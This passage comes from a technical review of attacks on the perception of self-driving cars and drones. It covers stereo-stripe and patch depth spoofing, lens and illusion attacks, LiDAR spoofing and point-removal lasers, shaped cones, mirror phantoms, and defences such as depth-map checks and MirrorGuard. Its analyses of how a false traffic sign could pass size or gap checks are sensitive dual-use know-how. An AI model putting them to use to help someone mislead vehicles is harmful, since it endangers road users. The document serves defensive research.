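Whether the method would work in practice depends on the threshold, which the paper does not give, and on what the system does when it has no returns. In Qualcomm's test, LiDAR raised the precision of the "back of sign" label only from 0.81 to 0.83, while recall stayed at 0.97. Finding more backs would also have raised recall, so the gain probably came mostly from using strong returns to identify fronts that had been mislabelled as backs.

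A stricter threshold would reject more false signs, but it could also make the car ignore genuine ones. Electronic speed-limit signs produce their own light and may lack reflective sheeting. Qualcomm's data includes LED signs, but the paper gives no separate results for them. An attacker might also be able to make the car ignore a genuine sign by weakening its laser reflection without changing how it looks to a camera.

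### Comparing two depth maps

A car that uses distance to check signs needs to know whether its distance measurements are correct. The check that Zhang and colleagues propose, mentioned earlier, compares two depth maps of the same scene in four steps:

1. The software chooses one camera as the reference and compares its image with a second camera's to make a stereo depth map.
2. It makes another depth map by projecting the LiDAR points into the reference image. In the version without LiDAR, it uses a third camera instead.
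3. It expresses both maps as shifts between stereo images and compares them pixel by pixel. A pixel is inconsistent if the two shifts differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the smaller one.
4. It raises an alarm if the share of inconsistent pixels is higher than a threshold based on recordings without attacks.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 sets of sensor data from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, and simulated the attacks in software. They attacked the LiDAR by adding a false surface 2.5 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, between 6 and 10 metres from the car, and the cameras by adding a round patch of glare. When nothing detected the attacks, a LiDAR-based detector reported the false surface as an obstacle in 986 of 1,000 cases. Glare reduced a camera-based detector's average precision for cars from 84.62% to 61.53%, though neither measurement involved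 traffic signs.

In most recordings without attacks, fewer than 20% of the pixels were inconsistent, but most attacks raised the share above 25%. With the threshold set so that 1% of normal recordings would trigger an alarm, the check detected 99.89% of attacks with one LiDAR and two cameras, and 99.97% with three cameras. A simpler check, which compared the objects detected by two sensors, caught at most 67% of attacks.

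The 1% false-alarm rate is a setting, and the paper does not report how many false alarms the check would cause on other roads. Even at that rate, a car checking ten frames a second would get a false alarm every ten seconds on average, unless it waited for several flagged frames in a row. The three-camera result is encouraging for camera-only cars, but the same stereo network produces both maps, so anything that misleads it could cause the same error in both.

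With a fourth sensor, the method can also work out which one is under attack. Suppose a car has a LiDAR and three cameras, and camera 3 is the reference. The software makes three depth maps, each combining camera 3 with one of the other sensors, and compares them in pairs:

| Sensor under attack | LiDAR map and camera 1 map | LiDAR map and camera 2 map | Camera 1 map and camera 2 map |
|---|---|---|---|
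| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| LiDAR | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Camera 1 | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Camera 2 | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Camera 3 | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |

The method correctly identified the attacked sensor in 98.15% of attacks on average. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with one LiDAR and any number of cameras, it can identify every attacked sensor if at least three sensors are unaffected. The proof assumes that an attacked sensor's maps always disagree with the others by more than the threshold.

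This assumption fails for small attacks. The check detected over 90% of attacks when glare covered about 24% of the image, but only a small share when it covered 5% to 15%. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable because patches this small did little harm to vehicle detection. That reasoning does not apply to signs, because a stop sign 100 pixels wide covers less than 2% of an image the size of KITTI's, so glare could hide it completely without triggering the alarm.

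A designer could compare the maps only around each sign, but the tolerance of 3 pixels is then too loose. With the stereo camera assumed earlier, an object at 50 metres has a shift of 12 pixels, so any distance between 40 and 67 metres would count as agreement. The comparison could not distinguish a sign from a wall 5 metres behind it. At 20 metres, the range narrows to about 18 to 22 metres, which is useful, but a car at 50 km/h would then be too close to stop in time.

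### Strong returns, but few of them

A lack of LiDAR returns from signs was one of the main reasons Qualcomm abandoned its first detector. Retroreflective sheeting makes each return from a sign unusually strong, but the number of returns depends on the sign's size, its distance and the spacing of the beams.

The Texas A&M Unmanned Systems Lab used a 16-beam LiDAR with a range of 100 metres, but could realistically detect signs only up to about 25 metres away, according to its undated project page, *Sign Detection with LIDAR*. The beams are 2 degrees apart vertically, which is 87 centimetres at 25 metres, so a stop sign 0.75 metres high can fit between them.

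A single strong return can reveal that something reflective is there, but reading a sign takes many more. In *LIDAR for Maintenance of Pavement Reflective Markings and Retroreflective Signs*, a 2018 study for Oregon's transport department, Olsen, Parrish and colleagues found that people could read contrasting text and symbols in LiDAR intensity data if the points were dense enough. But they used a surveying scanner, which is designed to record dense points, whereas a vehicle's LiDAR gets few returns from a distant sign.

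Brightness also seems more useful than shape for finding signs with LiDAR alone. In a test cited by Lazar and colleagues, the makers of the Zenseact dataset found that a LiDAR-only detector had an average precision of 0.42 for the fronts of signs and 0.15 for the backs. A sign has the same outline from both sides, so the difference probably comes mostly from the reflective sheeting on the front.

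### Brightness as evidence that a sign is genuine

If official signs had a characteristic brightness, a car could use it to check whether a sign was genuine. Road authorities already measure sign reflectivity with a handheld retroreflectometer, which an inspector places against the sign. It shines light at a fixed angle and measures how much comes back. A LiDAR could replace the device only if strong laser returns corresponded to its high readings.

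*Improving Autonomous Vehicle Perception through Evaluating LiDAR Capabilities and Handheld Retroreflectivity Assessments* (2024) compares LiDAR and handheld measurements of traffic signs in Győr, Hungary. The researchers measured 160 signs with a handheld device and scanned some of them with LiDAR from two cars. The signs had two grades of sheeting, RA1 and the more reflective RA2. On the handheld device, RA2 signs averaged 263 and RA1 signs 37, a sevenfold difference. One car's LiDAR gave averages of 1,662 and 1,639, a 1.4% difference that was statistically significant but much too small to identify the grade of an individual sign. The other car's LiDAR showed no significant difference, though it scanned only six RA2 signs.

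One likely reason is that the returns were close to the strongest the first LiDAR could record. The researchers suggest this for the RA2 signs, nearly all of which gave readings in the highest range. The two instruments also measure different things. The handheld device uses visible light and covers a patch several centimetres across, while the LiDAR uses infrared and samples much smaller spots. Colour made little difference to the LiDAR readings.

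*Assessment of traffic sign retroreflectivity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), which compares the same two sheeting grades, also found only a limited correlation between LiDAR data and handheld measurements. It appears to come from the same research project, so it adds little independent evidence.

The LiDAR in Győr was much better at distinguishing signs from their surroundings. Using one of the cars, the researchers compared 60 signs with the 4-metre-square area around each. The signs had an average intensity of 2,192 and the surroundings 625. The dimmest sign measured 1,380, so a car with a threshold at that level would have accepted all 60 signs and probably rejected most of the surroundings, but not all, because the brightest surroundings measured 2,876.

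These results are promising, but 60 signs are far too few to justify rejecting signs automatically. Even with no errors in 60, the true rate of wrongly rejected signs could be as high as 5%, and the earlier example needed a rate of 1 in 100,000. The researchers also took these readings from 10 metres away and did not test posters or other false signs. The other car's LiDAR gave lower readings for the same signs, so each type of sensor would need its own threshold.

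The average intensity reading fell by only 9% between 10 and 20 metres, although the returning light should drop to about a quarter when the distance doubles. The LiDAR may have corrected its readings for distance, or the returns may have been too strong for it to register the full drop. The result is therefore weak evidence about readings at 50 or 100 metres. The Texas A&M lab also found that intensity dropped with distance for most signs.

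Olsen and colleagues showed the problem of excessively strong returns more directly. To test whether a scanner on a truck could replace handheld inspections, they set up signs in a maintenance yard and drove past them 12 times. The scanner recorded its maximum value even for signs in poor condition, including a stop sign so worn that the letter P was hardly recognisable. The worn area of that sign was at the maximum on every pass, and on some passes the whole sign was. The readings also changed with the angle of the scan.

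The strong reflections also caused errors of up to several metres in the measured distance. An error of 3 metres at 50 metres changes a sign's calculated width by only 6%, so the size test would still be usable. The gap test would be affected much more, because a sign on a wall could appear to stand in front of it, and the measured gap behind a free-standing sign could be badly wrong.

Olsen and colleagues also looked at data from another manufacturer's scanner, which reached its maximum on signs too but corrected the distance errors. The errors hardly affected the sign's post, so a LiDAR that gets returns from the post can use those returns to locate the sign. The study's scanners were surveying models from the 2010s, and newer vehicle LiDARs may handle bright signs better, as Waymo claims its latest model does.

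A suitable scanner may also measure reflectivity. Olsen and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which Ai and Tsai estimated the reflectivity of 35 stop signs from LiDAR data, with a typical error of only 3 to 4 units on the handheld scale. The Texas A&M lab believed after initial tests that it could distinguish four grades of sheeting, but its page gives no error rates. The limited correlation in Győr therefore does not rule out the method, but it shows that a car cannot simply treat raw intensity as a measure of reflectivity.

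None of these studies measured the effect of dirt separately. Laser light passes through a layer of dirt twice, so if the layer lets half the light through, only a quarter comes back. That could still be enough for the maximum reading up close, but from further away a dirty sign could fall below the threshold while a clean one stayed above it. Age also matters. In Győr, 46% of the RA1 signs failed the European reflectivity standard when measured by hand, so a car that accepted only signs meeting the standard would reject a large share of genuine ones.

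The more basic limitation is that attackers can buy retroreflective sheeting. Trucks and safety clothing also carry retroreflective material, and Tsuruoka and colleagues used it in their attack patches. A counterfeiter would have a reason to use it anyway, because drivers might notice at night that a sign without it looked unusually dark. With the right grade of sheeting, even a perfect reflectivity measurement would not reveal that the sign was counterfeit.

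## Experiments that falsify depth estimated from images

A camera-only system can run the size and gap tests only if its distance estimates are accurate. Researchers have falsified these estimates for camera pairs and single cameras, using striped patterns, printed patches, lamps and lenses. Their targets were cars, people and obstacles in the path of a drone or robot. None of these experiments used a traffic sign, so any conclusion about signs must be inferred from the geometry.

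### Why stripes confuse a pair of cameras

For each point in the left image, stereo software has to find the same point in the right image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the simplest method, block matching. The software takes a small window around a pixel in the left image and slides it along the same row of the right image. At each shift, it subtracts one window from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up. It keeps the shift with the lowest total and converts it into a distance.

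This works well as long as each patch of the scene looks different from its neighbours. On a repeating pattern, several shifts fit equally well. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this ambiguity among the basic difficulties of stereo vision. With the 2,000-pixel focal length and 30-centimetre camera gap used earlier, the shift in pixels is 600 divided by the distance in metres, so an object 20 metres away has a shift of 30 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the windows also match at shifts of 20 and 40 pixels, which correspond to distances of 30 and 15 metres.

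A false match can fit better than the true one. Suppose the true shift is 30.4 pixels and the stripes repeat every 10.4 pixels. Software that tests only whole-pixel shifts can get no closer than 0.4 pixels to the true match. The false match one stripe away is at exactly 20 pixels, so it fits perfectly and the software reports 30 metres. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to pixel sampling and calibration in stereo cameras in *Illusion of Depth*, and this kind of rounding is probably part of it.

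Better algorithms also take the surroundings into account. Semi-global matching, which Huang describes, adds a penalty wherever neighbouring pixels have different shifts. The penalty is small for a difference of one pixel, which is normal on a slanted surface, and larger for a bigger difference. If the area around the stripes clearly has a shift of 30 pixels, the penalty makes the algorithm more likely to choose 30 on the stripes too. But the algorithm can still choose a false match if it fits better by more than the penalty, and the penalty then helps to spread the wrong distance across the striped area.

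Neural networks learn to compare the two images, but the same ambiguity affects them. *MLG-Stereo* (2026) examines a new network's five worst results on a standard benchmark and describes ambiguous matching as a common problem for current designs.

### The University of Florida experiments

Bhupathiraju and colleagues used simple repeating patterns to control the distance that stereo systems estimate for real obstacles, without having to compute a pattern for a particular network. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, the attack could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

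The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system then estimated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that an attack lasting half a second could trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. They also showed in a simulator that the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h.

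The figures of 20 and 12 metres are the largest errors on one camera. They do not apply directly to a car with a different focal length and camera gap, but the ratio of estimated to true distance does. In the earlier example, an object 20 metres away appeared to be 30 metres away. When the car is 10 metres from the object, the true shift and the stripe spacing have both doubled, to 60 and 20 pixels. The false match is now at 40 pixels, which corresponds to 15 metres, again 1.5 times the true distance. If the software keeps selecting the same false match, the object appears too large by the same factor throughout the approach. Rounding could also make the software jump from one match to another, which would be easier to notice.

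Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the problem can arise without an attacker, for instance at a striped fence. Some genuine road signs also have repeating patterns, such as the chevrons at sharp bends and the striped boards at roadworks, so a size test based on stereo might wrongly reject them.

### Patches and lamps against stereo

Other teams have computed more elaborate patterns. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeated textures misled stereo networks in digital tests but worked poorly as physical patches. Adding regular gaps between the repeats made the patches much more effective. The improved patches misled two stereo networks and, in real-world conditions, an Intel RealSense camera.

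In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested patches from a moving vehicle, which is closer to how a car meets a sign. They drove a small ground vehicle to within 2 metres of two patches and recorded about 144 image pairs per test. The cameras were 1.8 metres above the ground and 30 centimetres apart, much like those on a car. The vehicle had no LiDAR to measure true distances, so the team used stereo estimates as the reference and relied on unique colours to keep them accurate.

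*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole car or person with a texture. In simulation, the texture made a human figure blend into the background of the depth map. It had little effect unless its design accounted for how it looks from both cameras. The researchers also used Baidu's open-source Apollo platform to test the consequences for a complete driving system.

*DoubleStar* (2021) uses two light sources instead of a pattern. The lights cause glare in both cameras, and the software may match one light in the left image with the other in the right. Suppose the lights are 20 metres away and 20 centimetres apart, and appear 20 pixels apart in each image. A correct match gives a shift of 30 pixels, but a crossed match gives 50 or 10, which corresponds to a distance of 12 or 60 metres.

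The researchers tested the attack on a DJI drone and stereo cameras, but not on a car. They could control the false distance only roughly, and they expect the attack may fail against vehicles that also use LiDAR or radar to detect obstacles. The method would work poorly with a false sign, because glare strong enough to mislead the stereo software could also make the sign unreadable.

### How a single camera can misjudge distance

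A network that estimates distance from one image has no second view to match. In *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) explain that such networks seem to rely on learned cues such as colour, shadows and an object's position in the image. They note that networks trained on video usually give distances on an unknown scale. Such a network may estimate that one object is twice as far away as another, but the size test needs the distance in metres.

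An attacker can exploit these cues with a computed patch. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) optimised the patch's shape and position as well as its pattern. They compared it on digital images with three earlier patches, by the teams of Yamanaka, Cheng and Guesmi. In one example, the network placed a car at 6.77 metres without a patch. The average error ranged from 1.45 metres with Yamanaka's patch to 19.18 metres with the new one, which covered a ninth of the car but changed the estimated distance over 98% of it. The researchers also tested their method physically. They claim an average error of more than 7 metres for the work as a whole.

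Flat patches work less well when the viewing angle or distance changes, so *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) covers the whole surface of a car with a camouflage texture. Angle would matter less for a patch on a sign, because traffic normally approaches from the front, but the patch has to work over tens of metres, so distance matters more.

Zhou and colleagues put a small lens about 5 centimetres in front of the camera. A concave lens makes objects look smaller, so the depth-estimation network overestimates their distance, and a convex lens does the opposite. They tested three networks with a smartphone camera and a prototype self-driving vehicle. The average error rate was 11.48% with concave lenses and 29.84% with convex ones. The attacker needs access to the victim's car, for example while it is parked, whereas a false sign can affect every car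 that passes.

A lens should hardly affect the size test, because its effects on the picture's apparent size and estimated distance cancel out. Suppose a picture of a sign is 20 metres away, and the lens shrinks it from 30 pixels wide to 24, so the network estimates that it is 25 metres away. The calculated width is still correct, at 24 × 25 / 2,000 = 0.3 metres.

According to Centrum.cz's *Dron sám vletí do člověka, stačí mu ukázat potištěný deštník*, a team at the University of California, Irvine, also misled three commercial drones that follow a person and judge distance from the person's apparent size. Each drone's software draws a box around the person in the image, and the drone moves to keep that box the same size. A pattern printed on an umbrella made the box shrink, so the drone flew closer. The DJI Neo crashed in 60% of test flights and the HoverAir X1 in 80%. The third model never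 crashed, but it came close enough for the researchers to catch it in a net. These results are stronger evidence than an error in a depth map because the drones were complete products flying under their own control, but the drones use a simpler distance cue than a car would.

### Pictures that appear to have depth

An ordinary picture can also create false depth. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of almost 3,000 scenes and 200,000 images in which something flat looks three-dimensional. The illusions fooled leading methods for single cameras, stereo pairs and multiple views. *Evaluation of the effect of optical illusion images on drone collision avoidance* (Kawaoka, Ebine and Mori, 2024) reports that illusion pictures misled stereo depth estimation, and that the errors could cause a simulated drone to hit an obstacle.

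A billboard might show a photograph of a stop sign on its post, with a street receding behind it. A network that estimates depth from a single camera could reconstruct the depth of the street in the photograph, including a gap behind the sign. The pictured sign would then pass the gap test, which is normally the best defence against billboards.

Measuring how often this happens is difficult because the reference distances can be wrong too. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) examines photographs of screens for which the published reference placed the panel nearer than the matching stereo images did, by about 2.9 pixels of shift. Judged against that reference, a method that measured the screen correctly would usually have counted as fooled, so the researchers calculated a new reference from the stereo images.

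### The error needed to defeat the size test

In the size test, an error in the distance changes the calculated width by the same factor. For a 0.3 metre picture at 20 metres to pass for a 0.75 metre stop sign, the software has to estimate its distance as 50 metres, 2.5 times the true value. If the test accepts widths within 10% of the standard, any estimate from 45 to 55 metres passes. A much larger error would not help the attacker, because the calculated width would be too big for a stop sign.

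The table applies the errors from Zhao, Li and colleagues' comparison to such a picture. This assumes that every error increased the estimated distance and that the estimated distance to a sign would change by the same factor as the distance to the car.

| Patch | Estimated distance of a car at 6.77 m | Factor | Apparent width of a 0.3 m picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamanaka and colleagues | 8.22 m | 1.2 | 0.36 m |
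| Cheng and colleagues | 13.96 m | 2.1 | 0.62 m |
| Guesmi and colleagues | 23.45 m | 3.5 | 1.04 m |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | 25.95 m | 3.8 | 1.15 m |
| Needed to pass as a stop sign | 16.93 m | 2.5 | 0.75 m |

The two strongest patches exceed the factor needed, and Zhao, Li and colleagues designed their method so that the attacker can choose a target distance. Errors of the necessary size are therefore achievable on cars, but it is much less clear that they are achievable on a sign. In an image from the camera assumed here, a car 1.8 metres wide spans about 530 pixels at 6.77 metres, so a patch with the same proportions and a ninth of the area spans about 177 pixels. A patch covering a ninth of the sign picture at 20 metres spans only 10 pixels. That is little room for a computed pattern, which must also keep the sign readable.

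The stripe attack has a similar limit. The shift has to drop from 30 pixels to 12, so the stripes would have to be 18 pixels apart, and they would hardly repeat within a picture only 30 pixels wide. Finer stripes would fit, but they would create other false matches closer to the true one. An error of 20 metres, the largest on the ZED2, would make the picture appear 40 metres away and 0.6 metres wide, which is still too small.

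An attacker can pass the size test more easily by printing the picture at full size than by falsifying its distance. Falsifying the distance would be more useful against the gap test, where smaller errors are enough. Suppose a full-size stop sign is printed on a wall 25 metres away, where its shift is 24 pixels. To make the sign appear 5 metres in front of the wall, the attacker must increase the shift to 30 pixels, a change of 6. If the wall is 50 metres away, the same gap requires a change of only 1.3 pixels.

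It is also easier to make a genuine sign fail the size test than to make a small picture pass. If a stop sign 0.75 metres wide is 20 metres away but the software estimates the distance as 15 metres, the sign appears to be only 0.56 metres wide. A car that ignored every sign of the wrong size would drive past it.

### Defences

Adversarial training adds attacked images, labelled with the correct distances, to a network's training data. It may help against patterns like those in the training data, but it cannot remove an ambiguity in the images themselves. If stripes fit equally well at three shifts, the network needs other evidence to choose between them.

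Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences did not stop their attack. Their own defence uses similarity scores, which measure how well each possible shift fits. For traditional algorithms, the software can recognise a repeating pattern and avoid a false match. For neural networks, they modified the models. They tested the defences in simulation and with a real vehicle, but the University of Florida release gives no success rates. Even a warning that the distance is uncertain would be useful for a sign check.

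Yao and colleagues' defence against illusions combines a depth estimate from stereo with one from a single image. A vision-language model uses general knowledge about the scene to help choose the more reliable estimate in each case. They report better results than existing methods on these illusions. But a picture of a traffic sign on a post shows a plausible scene, so general knowledge may help less there than with a street painted on a wall.

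Using several frames can help against brief attacks. At 40 km/h, a car travels 5.6 metres during a half-second attack. Software that waited for one second of consistent measurements would ignore the attack, but the car would travel 11 metres before it reacted to a real obstacle. The delay matters less for a sign that comes into view early. Waiting does not help against stripes that stay in place, because the false distance can remain consistent from frame to frame.

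A third camera could resolve the ambiguity if the gaps between the cameras differ. Suppose one pair is 30 centimetres apart and another is 20 centimetres apart. For the striped object at 20 metres, the first pair has matches at 15, 20 and 30 metres, and the second at about 13, 20 and 40. Only 20 metres appears in both lists, although both pairs would also agree on 10 metres if they matched stripes further apart in the images. Zhang and colleagues' check of three-camera depth maps uses a similar comparison, but they tested it against glare, not repeating patterns.

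Comparing the estimated distance with odometry, the car's own measurement of how far it has travelled, should work especially well for signs because they are stationary. Suppose stereo software places a picture 0.3 metres wide at 50 metres when it is really at 20. If the false distance stays 2.5 times too large, then after the car has driven 5 metres the picture appears to be at 37.5 metres, 12.5 metres closer than before, which is impossible for a stationary sign. If the attacker instead made the distance fall by the correct 5 metres, to 45, the calculated width would grow from 0.75 to 0.9 metres. An attacker using a stationary picture of the wrong size therefore cannot keep both its speed and its size plausible for long.

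This is a geometrical argument, and it needs measurements further apart than the consecutive frames that GhostBusters' depth network compares. It also fails in the earlier example of a picture on a vehicle driving at 60% of the following car's speed. Multiplying the distance by 2.5 makes the gap appear to close as fast as it would for a stationary sign, while the calculated width stays at 0.75 metres.

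## Experiments that falsify LiDAR and sensor fusion

A LiDAR measures distance by timing its own laser pulses, so the stripes and illusions that mislead image-based depth estimation do not affect it. Researchers have misled LiDAR systems in three ways: by shining a second laser into the sensor, by shaping objects so that the detection software misses them, and by redirecting the beams with mirrors. Their targets were cars, pedestrians and traffic cones. None of the experiments tested whether a vehicle would accept a false sign or reject a genuine one, so the consequences for signs have to be inferred.

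### False returns from a second laser

If an attacker's laser sends a pulse into the LiDAR receiver that is stronger than the real reflection, the LiDAR records that pulse instead. The pulse's timing sets the false distance, and a delay of 10 nanoseconds adds 1.5 metres.

The simplest attack waits for a LiDAR pulse and sends back a copy. The copy cannot arrive earlier than a real reflection from the attacker's position, so it cannot create an object closer than the attacker. To create a closer object, he has to predict the next pulse. For example, an attacker 10 metres away who wants a false return at 5 metres has to fire at the same moment as the LiDAR, because his light takes 33 nanoseconds to reach it, the same time a real pulse takes to travel 5 metres and back. He can do this only if the LiDAR fires in a fixed pattern.

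In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used this method on Velodyne's 16-beam VLP-16 LiDAR to try to make Baidu's Apollo software detect a false obstacle about 5 metres ahead of the car. At first they failed, whatever shape they gave the false points. Their laser could cover only 8 degrees horizontally, or 70 centimetres at that distance, and Apollo's network did not recognise such a narrow cluster as an obstacle.

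The researchers then searched for arrangements of points that the network would accept. An ordinary optimiser succeeded in 30% of cases because it often got stuck on a poor solution. The rate rose to about 75% when they tried many starting positions first. The search required full knowledge of the network. They used a real laser to measure which points they could create, but modelled those points in software for the search. In Apollo's simulator, using recorded driving data, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept another car waiting at a traffic light.

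A camera could expose a false LiDAR obstacle, because the image would show an empty road. The frustum attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues published in 2022, avoids this by using a real object that the camera sees. A box around a car in the image gives the car's direction but not its distance. Any point that would appear inside the box lies in a pyramid-shaped region, called a frustum, that starts at the camera. False LiDAR returns anywhere in that region match the box, so the fusion software may place the car at the wrong distance.

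The early physical tests were far from road conditions. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of them. None worked from further than 15 metres or against a target moving faster than 5 km/h, and the frustum attack's physical test used a stationary LiDAR 5 metres away.

### Newer LiDARs and attacks at driving speed

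Newer LiDARs have two features that make false returns harder to create. Timing randomisation varies when each pulse leaves, so an attacker cannot predict it. If the timing varies by 100 nanoseconds, false points meant for one surface scatter over 15 metres. With pulse fingerprinting, the LiDAR appears to send pairs of pulses a particular gap apart and to accept only reflections with the same gap. Manufacturers added fingerprinting to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with one another, but it also helps against attackers.

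Most early experiments used only the VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to newer models, covering nine LiDARs and three main types of detector, trained on five datasets. According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*, the newer models' features were effective against false objects, but an attack that hides real objects worked on both old and new models.

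Hiding an object is easier than faking one because the attacker does not need to control where the false points appear. The attacker sends pulses at a high rate, and they overwrite the real reflections without synchronisation. Fingerprinting checks the gap between pulses and blocks most of the false ones, but some have the right gap by chance. A higher pulse rate produces more chance matches but overheats and weakens the attacker's laser.

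For their 2025 tests, Sato and colleagues developed a version of the attack that uses partial knowledge of the LiDAR's scan to give the laser time to cool. They could then send pulses more than 25 times as often. On three commercial LiDARs, the attack removed over 96% of the points in a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

The same team built a roadside device that could follow a car driving at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. The original removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which the researchers give as the braking distance at that speed. Stopping in 20 metres would require very hard braking. At the moderate braking rate assumed earlier, a car needs 46 metres, so it would have to start braking while the attack was still working. The version designed for fingerprinted pulses succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away.

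The team also placed at least 1,000 false points in the LiDAR data of a car travelling at 60 km/h. This attack relies on predictable timing, so it threatens vehicles that still carry older LiDARs.

In a separate test, the team attacked a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect an obstacle the size of an SUV and crashed into it. According to Sato and colleagues' project page, the vehicle had a Velodyne VLP-32c LiDAR and drove at 5 km/h on a private road at night. The experiments therefore show that the removal attack works at 60 km/h and can cause a crash at 5 km/h, but they do not show that it causes a crash at 60 km/h. The researchers also assumed a straight, flat road and a known LiDAR height.

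A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but it would need more pulses. Twice as many pulses would double the laser's average power, which could endanger people's eyes. Making each pulse weaker instead would reduce the LiDAR's range.

Attackers may not need light to falsify LiDAR data. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manipulated LiDAR output with electromagnetic interference in *PhantomLiDAR*. A fingerprint identifies the light entering the sensor, so it might not stop interference that acts on the electronics behind the receiver.

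### Objects shaped to be missed

Detection software can misinterpret LiDAR data even when every measurement is correct. To save time, many systems divide the scene into a grid and give a neural network a summary of each cell, such as the number of returns and their average height. A small dent in an object can move returns into another cell or change these summaries. An attacker can search for the dents that most reduce the network's confidence. An earlier method, LiDAR-Adv (2019), reshaped objects to mislead detectors that used LiDAR alone.

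Dents also change an object's outline and shading in the camera image. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this to attack both sensors with one object. Their software started with a model of an ordinary traffic cone, simulated how it would look to a camera and a LiDAR, and calculated how to move each corner of the model so that the system would miss the cone. After many repetitions of these steps, the cone looked slightly worn or broken.

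The researchers attacked the fusion software of Apollo and Autoware, which they knew in full. When they tried their objects on a fusion algorithm other than the one they had optimised for, the success rate averaged about 75%. The main tests differed in how much of a real driving situation they included:

| Test | Sensors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three types of object added to 100 recorded driving scenes | Camera and LiDAR, simulated | Missed in more than 91% of cases |
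| 3D-printed object in front of a vehicle's LiDAR | LiDAR only | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature scene with 20 random positions | Real camera and LiDAR | Missed at 85% to 90% of positions |
| Apollo driving in a simulator | Camera and LiDAR, simulated | Hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one |

There is strong evidence that two sensors can fail together, which fusion is supposed to prevent. The evidence that this would happen in real driving is weaker, because the researchers tested both real sensors only in a miniature setup and the complete driving system only in a simulator.

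A car could also stop for any solid group of LiDAR returns in its lane, whether or not the network recognises it. This rule should be harder to defeat by denting a cone, since the dented cone still reflects the laser. But the car would also stop for false returns that resemble no particular object.

### Mirrors that add or hide objects

When a LiDAR beam hits a mirror, it continues to another object and returns by the same route. The LiDAR has no record of the turn, so it adds up the two parts of the path and places the object straight ahead:

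measured distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the object

If the mirror is 6 metres away and the object is 4 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR reports an object 10 metres away, behind the mirror. A mirror can also direct the beams away from a real object, so the LiDAR gets no returns from the object.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) tested both effects outdoors with an Ouster OS1-128, a 128-beam LiDAR, on the roof of a stationary car. The researchers put a mirror in front of a 50-centimetre-tall traffic cone 4 metres from the car, and the cone disappeared from the LiDAR data at all four mirror angles. An opaque board would also have hidden the cone, but the car would have detected the board. With the mirror, the driving software, Autoware, received returns from the ground and marked the space as free.

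The researchers created a false object by placing an array of mirror tiles at the corner of a turn. The mirrors can reflect the LiDAR beams back onto the car's own side, so the car detects a copy of itself in its path. The car approached from about 20 metres away at 8 km/h. With two tiles, Autoware reported an unknown object, which its planning software still treated as an obstacle. With four tiles, it reported a car with 65% confidence, and with six the confidence rose to 74%.

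The researchers then let Autoware drive, also at 8 km/h, and the car stopped for the phantom in every successful attack. The angle of the mirrors determined when it stopped. At 30 degrees, the phantom appeared only when the car was within a few metres of the mirrors, and the car stopped abruptly. At 60 degrees, the car stopped before entering the turn. In a simulator with a second car behind, the sudden stop led to a rear-end collision in all three arrangements they report.

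Pulse fingerprinting and timing randomisation do not help against mirrors because every return comes from the LiDAR's own pulse. Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera. Where the LiDAR reported a car, the thermal image showed only pavement at its normal temperature, and the mirror used to hide the cone stood out as a cool rectangle. Hot weather can reduce this contrast, and thermal cameras have low resolution, so may miss small or distant mirrors. The researchers also suggest flagging objects that appear in the LiDAR data but not in the camera image.

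### Removing mirror phantoms from LiDAR data

Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, propose a defence that needs no extra sensor. The software filters the LiDAR data before any other part of the driving system uses it:

1. It finds large, flat, upright surfaces that could be mirrors.
2. It looks for groups of returns that seem to lie behind one of these surfaces, in directions that the surface covers. A mirror is opaque, so such returns cannot have come straight from an object there.
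3. It checks how bright these returns are. The light reflects off the mirror twice, so a mirror that reflects 80% of it each time leaves only 64%. In the real recordings, phantoms were only 14% to 17% as bright as the background at the same distance, partly because of the surfaces they mirrored.
4. If the pattern lasts for enough scans, the software deletes the returns.

In nine recordings from Yahia and colleagues' experiments, the filter removed 96.31% of the returns from the phantom car, and 98.30% of the returns it removed belonged to a phantom. It wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other returns. Two defences designed for laser attacks, CARLO and ADoPT, missed all 191 phantoms in the same recordings.

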